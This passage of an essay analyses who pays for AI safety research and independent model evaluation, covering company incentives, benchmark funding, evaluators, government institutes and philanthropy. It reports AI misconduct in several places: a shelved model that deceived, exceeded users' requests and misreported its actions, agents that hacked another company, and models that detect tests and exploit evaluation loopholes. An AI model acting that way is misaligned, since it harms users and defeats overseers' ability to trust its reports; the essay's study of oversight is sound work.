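Under the same assumptions, if the developer charged for each unit of use instead of charging a subscription, its own safety level would fall from 6.25 to about 4.1. A per-unit fee raises the deployer's cost on every sale and causes it to lose business to rivals, so each dollar the developer collects costs the deployer more than a dollar.

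### What the model leaves out

Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors, such as toxic language and bad advice, which become predictably less common as the developer adds training data. The model leaves out catastrophic risk. A catastrophe would also violate two of the model's assumptions, that the cost of too little safety training is small compared with a deployer's business and that no company goes bankrupt.

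The model also leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as the victims of AI-generated sexual images, even in the version that includes harm to customers.

Most importantly for shared safety research, the developer in the model buys training for its own product, so rivals have no published method to copy. Suppose instead that a safety finding would save the same amount for each of the developer's own ten deployers and each of forty others who use competitors' AI models. The developer could collect half of what its own deployers saved and nothing from the others, so it would capture 10 percent of the total savings instead of 50 percent.

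Tsoy briefly considers a market with several developers and argues that competition would lower access fees without changing what they spend on safety. This gives some reason to think that commercial incentives for product safety work can survive competition, but we can't infer from it whether companies would pay for research that helps their competitors.

### What companies published up to 2024

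If companies fund only the safety work that their customers reward, their research should cluster in areas that improve products. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and an online archive of research papers, and assigned each paper to the category that fitted it best.

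| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Whether models seek power, and how to prevent it | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 |
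| Model organisms (simple examples of misbehaving models, built for study) | 1 |
| Risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Of the 80 papers, 41 are on human feedback or robustness, the areas with the clearest uses in products. That is roughly what the customers' argument predicts, although some of the feedback papers may be about methods, like debate, that were not yet commercially useful.

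Customer demand is a weaker explanation for the 19 interpretability papers. Regulation may be part of the reason, since many governments were considering rules that would require explanations for AI systems' decisions in important settings. But companies also find interpretability research easier to publish than some robustness research, which could show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. A count of papers may therefore exaggerate how much companies spend on interpretability.

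Because of this problem, Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research, published or not, would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. They found three areas with few or no papers where they didn't expect these incentives to grow much: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They expected slow progress in these areas without money or work from governments, charities or universities.

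They left control of possibly misaligned models off this list, even though the companies had published nothing on it. Control means limiting the damage a model can do even if it has goals its developer didn't intend, for example by monitoring what it does or confining it to a sealed computer system. By 2026 OpenAI was spending heavily on such measures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring added 20 percent to the computing needed for development, and that OpenAI didn't plan to pass the cost directly to customers.

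OpenAI had its own reasons to fund control research. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. A developer is in trouble if its model breaks into another company's computers during a test, even if the model is not yet on sale. Control went from having no published papers to being a large expense in about two years, partly because the developer itself could now be harmed by a failure.

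The number of papers on a subject is a poor guide to how much companies spent on it, because one paper may take a researcher a few weeks while another may require an expensive training run. The 80 papers show which subjects the companies were willing to publish on, but not whether they spent enough on them.

### Research on models after their release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* uses a larger and somewhat newer sample. Its researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by six American universities and five companies (the three that Delaney and colleagues studied, plus Meta and Microsoft). They used an AI model to help identify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. Their definition was broader than Delaney and colleagues' and included problems that appear once people are using a product.

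About 15 percent of the companies' papers were on safety or reliability, compared with about 12 percent of the universities'. Under a simple version of the public-good argument, universities would have the higher share, because they don't need to sell anything. But the category includes reliability research that improves products, so the comparison doesn't show that companies are more generous than universities.

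Within safety research, the companies focused increasingly on aligning and testing models before release, and less on problems such as bias in released models. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with risky uses of AI, and found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, false answers or copyright.

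Besides hurting sales or inviting regulation, research on these subjects could expose a company to lawsuits. Character.AI, for example, faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A study of how often chatbots have these effects could help plaintiffs, so a company has a reason not to publish one. This goes further than Arrow's argument, because a finding that helps an opponent in court can cost the company money beyond what it spent on the research.

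However, the universities had no products to protect, and only 6 percent of their papers covered the same subjects. One reason may be that they lacked the data. Companies can see how people use their models and when things go wrong, but outside researchers usually rely on public tests, small collections of reported incidents, and old or heavily summarised records of conversations. The companies may avoid research on released models because it could hurt them, while the universities can't do much of it even when they want to. The keyword search may also have missed relevant papers from both groups.

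The pattern is also odd because customers care a lot about false answers and coding errors, so companies should be working hard on them. They probably are, but they have little reason to tell competitors how they fixed a problem. According to the study, companies revise their models in response to testing and users' experiences, their research teams have moved closer to their product teams, and they increasingly keep findings to themselves.

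It is hard to test the theory by counting papers, because companies publish only the research they are willing to share. Much of their product safety work stays secret, so published papers can't show that companies favour it. Companies do give away some useful research by publishing it, though. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the six universities, which suggests that many other researchers build on it.

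The newer sample ends in March 2025, before the incidents and pauses of 2026, so it can't show whether the companies have since put more effort into preventing autonomous models from doing harm after release.

### Why companies pay for research they give away

AI companies may fund safety work partly because the people who run them care about the risks. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They left values out of their analysis because it was unclear how a founder's concern would affect the choice between, say, interpretability and robustness. They also warned that companies might become more driven by profit as the sums at stake grew.

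Even a company that cares only about profit can have reason to fund safety research if its employees value it. A researcher who worries about AI risk may take or keep a job because the company lets them work on safety and publish the results. The company then gets a private return on shared research through recruitment, which in Olson's terms is a separate reward for contributing. This source of funding is fragile, though, because it favors research that scientists enjoy and want their names on, which may not be the research that would reduce risk the most.

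Access to models gives companies another reason to do certain research themselves. A university may be unable to study the most advanced models in detail before their release, so if the developer doesn't do this work, perhaps nobody will. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can make progress on interpretability without the largest models, which makes it well suited to universities. A developer that concentrates on research only it can do may be dividing the work sensibly, even if it seems to neglect everything else. Access can also change. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations assess its safeguards from inside the company.

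Regulation can also give companies a private reason to do work that protects the public. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company also says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. If so, current rules don't explain all of its safety spending. A company may exceed them because it expects stricter ones or hopes to persuade governments that stricter ones are unnecessary.

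All of these explanations predict that companies will do some shared research, so we can't tell which one is correct just by observing that they do. The explanations differ in what they predict if conditions change. Research that depends on founders' values could shrink when investors gain influence, and research that depends on recruitment could shrink when companies need fewer researchers, but work that customers pay for should survive both changes.

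### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to withhold a finished model is a useful case because the company gave something up. It had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only that September.

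On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. It did worse than the previous model on a test of whether it stayed within its authorised task and another of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

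OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 shows that alignment tests can stop a product that a company expected to sell. It is also good evidence against the strongest version of the public-good argument, in which competition forces every developer to release whatever it has. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously.

But customers would pay to avoid both failures. A business that hands its accounts to an AI agent doesn't want the agent to open other files and then lie about it. Suppose the release would have earned OpenAI an extra $400 million before its next model was ready, but had a 10 percent chance of causing an incident that cost the company $5 billion in lost customers and legal bills. The expected loss would have been $500 million, so a company that cared only about profit would have shelved the model too.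 These figures are invented, and OpenAI's real ones might have favored release, but they show how a company can give up a lot of income by shelving a model and still be making the more profitable choice.

Shelving the model was also a limited sacrifice for OpenAI. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went without a better model to sell for a fairly short time. It could probably use much of what it had learned from the shelved model.

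It would be stronger evidence that OpenAI will pay for diffuse benefits if the company gave up something customers wanted in order to protect other people. Its pause in some of its training that August comes closer. One reason for the pause was the risk of serious cyberattacks, many of whose victims would never have been OpenAI's customers. But the Hugging Face incident had just shown that a dangerous model could embarrass the company, so it is hard to separate concern for the public from self-protection.

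Neither decision funded much shared safety research. When OpenAI withholds a model, the public avoids the risk from that model, but other developers don't learn how to make theirs more honest. They do learn something from what OpenAI publishes. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI released *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines on safeguards, working practices and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves, which any developer can read for free. The guidelines are a real contribution, but writing down a practice the company already follows costs far less than developing it or running it every day.

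Jackson mainly objects to a private company deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI's incentives partly support this objection. Its customers and safety staff seem to have wanted the same thing in September, but they may not next time, for instance if a model serves its users perfectly and also makes it easier for them to attack others. If a competitor has already released a similar model without safeguards, the 2025 clause lets OpenAI relax its own requirements.

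OpenAI has since asked for rules that would also apply to its competitors. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The same summary reports that OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and that the company described its own pause in training as a competitive disadvantage.

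A company in Olson's intermediate group would behave this way, since it is willing to bear a cost if the few others do too but reluctant to bear it alone. Common rules might also suit OpenAI commercially, because a large developer can afford compliance costs that would keep smaller ones out of the market. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the proposal leaves open exactly where the first limit would be and how a developer would pass the check.

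## Who pays for independent evaluation of AI models?

OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks would need someone to run the checks and someone to pay for them. The public has the most to gain from an honest result, but evaluators can't bill the public. The developer has the money and the model, but would prefer a favorable result. Business customers may also pay for tests, but usually narrower ones. A bank, for example, wants to know whether a model reads loan applications correctly and cares much less whether it would help someone build a weapon.

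If nobody pays for shared safety research, it does not get done. Evaluation can also fail in a worse way, because a payer who wants a particular answer may get a false result that other people then rely on.

### When bad news mainly helps outsiders

Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a serious flaw. A $1 million test would find the flaw, and repairing it would cost $30 million. Whether the developer wants the test depends on whom the flaw would hurt.

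| | Flaw deletes customers' files | Flaw helps criminals attack hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's loss if it releases the flaw | $100 million | $20 million |
| Developer's expected loss without the test | $10 million | $2 million |
| Developer's expected cost of testing and repair | $4 million | $4 million |
| Harm to outsiders if it releases the flaw | None | $500 million |

Testing for the first flaw saves the developer $6 million on average, so it will hire someone to do it. Testing for the second leaves the developer $2 million worse off, although the test would spare outsiders an expected $50 million of harm. The developer would have no use for the second test even if it could hide the result. It would then leave the flaw alone, because the repair costs more than the $20 million it stands to lose.

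Developers look for some flaws of the second kind, for the same reasons they fund other shared safety work. But they have the strongest commercial reason to pay for tests that improve a product or produce a score they can advertise.

### Why let the developer pay?

The best argument for developer funding is that developers control access to their models. Anyone can test a model already on sale, but only its developer can let an evaluator see it before release, switch off its safeguards or show how staff use it internally. The developer's engineers also know where the model is likely to fail. Developers can also pay quickly, whereas many charities and governments take longer to approve a grant than the roughly two months between OpenAI's two Astra releases in 2026.

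It also seems fair for a company to pay for checks on the risks it creates. Few people think taxpayers should pay to inspect a private factory.

A developer that pays for an evaluation can usually also choose the evaluator, decide what to test and negotiate who learns the result. An evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

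The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to the organisation's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it approached several possible funders before OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study test problems that were unavailable to its competitors.

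Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI had asked for it before the announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI presented its new model o3 that December. Epoch AI then made the partnership public but did not explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know these details. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open with them.

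The rest became public in January 2025, after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. It also said the held-back set would allow scores to be verified independently, but that set was not yet finished. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But he said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-back problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

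There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and one of its researchers denied that the company had used them to guide the model's development. The score may have been legitimate, but outsiders had no way to check, and a verbal promise between a tester and its client gives them little assurance.

Epoch AI then promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public from the outset. It continued to work for OpenAI, which commissioned a harder set of problems.

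Some secrecy is hard to avoid in a benchmark, because published problems may end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. So a good benchmark often needs an owner to guard it, and the owner needs funding. On FrontierMath, a high score is good advertising and a low one harms nobody, but a contract like FrontierMath's would be more worrying for a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

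### An evaluator that refuses developers' money

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It relies on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute.

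METR's *Why donate?* says that many independent donors help keep its evaluations trustworthy. An evaluator can risk annoying one of 20 equal donors, because it would lose only 5 percent of its income, but it can't take the same risk with a developer that provides 60 percent.

But METR still depends on developers for access to models and for what it calls "significant free tokens". (Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for use.) A developer that disliked a report could withdraw both the access and the free tokens.

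Evaluators who get access from developers also have to keep some of what they learn confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only certain staff may see. Developers would probably share much less without such rules, but the rules also mean that readers of METR's reports can't check all of the evidence themselves.

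METR has gained access to AI companies despite refusing payment. In October 2025 it published reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and of OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. This weakens the claim that only a paid evaluator can get such access. However, all four companies took part voluntarily, and a company that expected an embarrassing result could have declined.

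Hiring is harder for an evaluator without commercial income. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that developers' arguments for the safety of their models are becoming more complex and depend increasingly on details of training. METR therefore has to compete with the developers for the same researchers. As AI products make more money, developers can pay researchers more, and donors have to give more just to keep the same evaluators.

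### Government institutes

Taxpayers are the buyer that comes closest to representing everybody. Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain its existing operations. That is less than £1 a year per person in Britain. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, twice its planned annual budget.

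The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is meant to detect biological threats, so this is less of a conflict of interest than if the two companies were paying for tests of their own products. But such a large gift still gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with the companies that its other institute tests.

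The American equivalent is much smaller. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, or about 3 cents per American, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

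Even $100 million would cost each American only about 30 cents a year. Taxpayers are a latent group in Olson's sense, so weak lobbying may partly explain the small budget. But British taxpayers are also a latent group, and their government spends far more per person, so political priorities must matter too.

A government evaluator can be independent of developers but not of politicians. By November 2026 the American centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Unpublished tests may still help the government respond to a threat,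 but hospitals can't use them to choose a model and outside researchers can't check them.

### What happened when factories could no longer choose their auditors

Inspectors in other industries have faced the same conflict of interest for much longer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to reduce it in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court had required many polluting factories there to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the state regulator.

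Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 factories that qualified for these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one.

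| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees, by negotiation | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of readings, without warning |

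The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent.

The new system's incentives seem to have caused the improvement, rather than an influx of more honest auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one.

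About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system. J-PAL, the research centre that supported the work, puts the reduction at 28 percent in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

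Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, though they call these figures far from definitive. They introduced the four changes together, so they can't separate their effects. The pay for accuracy probably helped, since reported pollution fell throughout the first year and jumped at the start of the second, when that pay began, but this comparison wasn't randomised.

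### How far does this carry over to AI?

In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors throughout the state. Under the permanent scheme, factories pay a fixed price for their audits, but software picks the auditor. This suggests that AI developers could pay for their own evaluations, as long as they couldn't choose the evaluator or bargain over the fee. The evidence for this arrangement is weaker because the experiment tested payment from a central fund.

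The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them, and there is no obvious reason why AI evaluators would be different. The remedy is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of similar factories, so an auditor could start work at a new factory with little preparation. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and an evaluator may need months to learn how one of these models works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where auditors have to invest in understanding each client.

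Checking an evaluator's work is also different for AI than for pollution. A pollution reading has a standard method, so a second team can repeat it and show that the first was wrong. AI is easier to check in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model for the second team, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, two honest evaluators may get the same wrong answer, and paying them for agreement would reward the mistake.

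The factories in Gujarat were legally required to submit audits, although many failed to do so. But most AI risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues wrote. The factories reduced their pollution because the regulator reading the reports could shut them down. An honest evaluation of an AI model may change little if the developer is the only reader with the power to act on it.

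### How the law can create a buyer

A legal requirement can create demand for evaluation where nobody would otherwise pay for it, as the Gujarat court's did in 1996. But that demand was for cheap, favourable reports. An evaluation law therefore has to specify who chooses the evaluator and who sees the result, as well as who pays.

The European Commission has become a possible buyer of evaluations. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. That would outweigh the saving from skipping the hospital test in the example above, if the Commission is likely to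 find out.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it on their behalf. These experts would work for a client that doesn't sell AI products, and they wouldn't need the developer's goodwill to get access. METR already has a contract to advise the Commission's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, though the contract provides only a small part of METR's income.

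The Commission's powers are closer to an investigation than to a routine inspection. It can evaluate a model if the developer's information isn't enough to judge whether the developer has followed the law, or to investigate a serious EU-wide risk. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so these powers may not cover some of the most dangerous work inside companies.

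American policy relies more on cooperation. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it hadn't published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what a developer has agreed to or whether it has kept its word. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would combine a permanent federal centre with safety rules for advanced models and override many state AI laws.

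Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. As The Next Web described it in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence. That would make it easier to expand a field with few qualified people, but the government would have no licence to revoke if an evaluator misled it. But licensing is a weak safeguard on its own. Gujarat's auditors were all licensed, and the regulator could cancel their licences for false reports, but it rarely checked.

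Anthropic's bill would also let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If an evaluator truthfully reported a serious danger that was neither imminent nor catastrophic, the government would have no power to stop the release.

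## Who funds the safety work that companies leave, and is it enough?

Outside the AI companies, charitable donors are the main source of money for shared safety research, and one organisation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), provides most of it. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the work) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

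These amounts are promises, and some cover several years. Recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Researchers will therefore probably spend well under $1 billion of Coefficient's money in 2026.

The next largest source may be the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a category that includes much more than AI safety. Other funders also publish figures, but these cover different periods and kinds of work.

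| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | $266 million from 2018 to mid-2026 | Reducing risks from AI, mostly by advising other donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million being finalised in 2026 | AI model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people |
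| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026 | AI safety, animal welfare and other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million in 2025 | Mostly AI (about $29 million) |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | One programme of academic research on AI safety |

The five smaller amounts total $540 million, about half of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 alone. This comparison overstates the smaller amounts, because the total includes eight years of Longview's giving and a lot of work on other subjects.

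Governments contribute less. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research with money from government, charities and companies. The project makes grants of up to £1 million, and OpenAI has promised it £5.6 million, according to Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*. The institute chooses which projects to fund, so a developer can pay for research without picking the researchers, much as Gujarat's factories pay for audits without picking the auditor. But neither Britain nor the United States has a funder for AI safety on the scale of the NIH in medicine.

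### Are rich donors Olson's exception?

Self-interest can't explain why a billionaire funds AI safety, even though the billionaire resembles the one large member who, in Olson's theory, pays for everyone. Suppose a $1 billion research programme would reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by 1 in 10,000. That reduction is worth $1,000 to someone who values their own life at $10 million. A billionaire who would pay $10 billion to stay alive should value it at $1 million, only a thousandth of the programme's cost.

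The programme is worth $340 billion to 340 million Americans, at $1,000 each. A donor who gives strangers' gains just 1 percent of the weight of their own would value it at $3.4 billion and pay the whole cost. So a single donor can fund a diffuse benefit, but only if they have a fortune and some concern for strangers.

Many people share the concern but are not wealthy, and they have supplied very little of the money. Longview opened its Emerging Challenges Fund to any donor in August 2022. More than 2,000 people and organisations gave to it, and it granted a little over $3.5 million for work on AI, engineered pandemics and similar risks, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. That is roughly $1,750 per donor over four years. Longview is now closing the fund. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is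 about 45 times the total the fund had granted.

### How donors' views affect the direction of research

When a few people supply most of the money, their opinions decide which research gets done. Coefficient Giving gave a little over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that just over $200 million of that came from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, so the couple provided roughly four-fifths.

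Other large donors have different priorities. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants more work on restricting AI, for instance through speed limits and off-switches. Macroscopic is interested in how advanced AI systems might cooperate. Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now considers that "only one part of the puzzle". This work all has diffuse benefits, and whether a project gets funded depends a lot on whether a rich person finds it convincing.

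So far, this funding has filled some of the gaps that Delaney and colleagues found in companies' published research. Redwood was a pioneer of research on controlling models that may be misaligned, and Macroscopic's interest in cooperation covers some of the risks that arise when AI systems interact. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI needed outside help and brought in two organisations, including Redwood, whose expertise donors had funded (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

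The public has no vote on these funding choices and can't always see them. Longview runs a private fund for AI work, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* offers the fund's first spending report to people considering giving more than $100,000. There may be good reasons for not disclosing some grants, but the people the research is supposed to protect have no easy way to find out what it covers.

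### Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation held shares and share rights in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025 percent of the value of those holdings. Its giving has since grown quickly. It approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times story.

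Most of the OpenAI Foundation's money is for causes other than AI safety. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor) lists four areas: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience (which includes safety), and community programmes. The foundation has announced more than $125 million for open health data alone, nearly as much as the whole resilience programme was preparing to give. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) justifies that spending on the grounds that no single institution may have enough incentive to pay for data that would help everyone. The same argument applies to shared safety research, but the foundation was slower to build up its safety funding. Its job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, seeks a "founding grantmaker" for the programme.

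The foundation also has a conflict of interest. If a study made customers or regulators more worried about OpenAI's models and the company's value fell by 1 percent, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, 13 times what the resilience programme was preparing to give. But a serious accident could cost it much more, so it has a financial reason to fund research to prevent one. Its incentive is weakest for research on harms that affect outsiders but not OpenAI. There is no public evidence that it has refused a grant because of this conflict, and Zaremba says he wants independent institutions to evaluate models.

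### Will there soon be much more money?

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which would let founders and staff sell their shares. The writer Nan Ransohoff made a similar estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year, which would require donors to spend 10 to 27 percent of $370 billion in assets each year.

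AI donors may not spend the money that quickly. Many rich Americans give through donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose a charity later. Fortune (2026) reports that these funds hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it a year. If AI donors matched that average, the total would be near the top of Ransohoff's range. But individual donors have no deadline, so they may wait 12 years or never choose a charity.

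Safety research competes with other causes for the money. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the think tank Center for Global Development (CGD), includes proposals to spend it on vaccination and the health of mothers and newborns.

PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to estimate how much philanthropic money would be available for AI safety. In his main scenario, funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level. Almost all of the increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, whose shares he assumes become easy to sell in the same year. He also assumes that the field could use only $0.92 billion of the money well in 2028 and could not use all of it well until 2033.

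Some of these numbers already look wrong. He puts the whole field's funding at $0.22 billion in 2025, but Coefficient alone committed $0.35 billion that year. Coefficient expects to commit more in 2026 than he thinks the whole field could use well in 2028. His narrower definition of AI safety and Coefficient's multi-year grants may explain part of the difference. His figure for the OpenAI Foundation, $3.17 billion a year for AI safety, is about 24 times what the resilience programme was preparing to give to all its subjects. He rightly calls the model a scenario, not a forecast.

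Stan points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. If their shares fell by half, that funding could too, although the models already in use would be no safer.

### Present harms and paying customers

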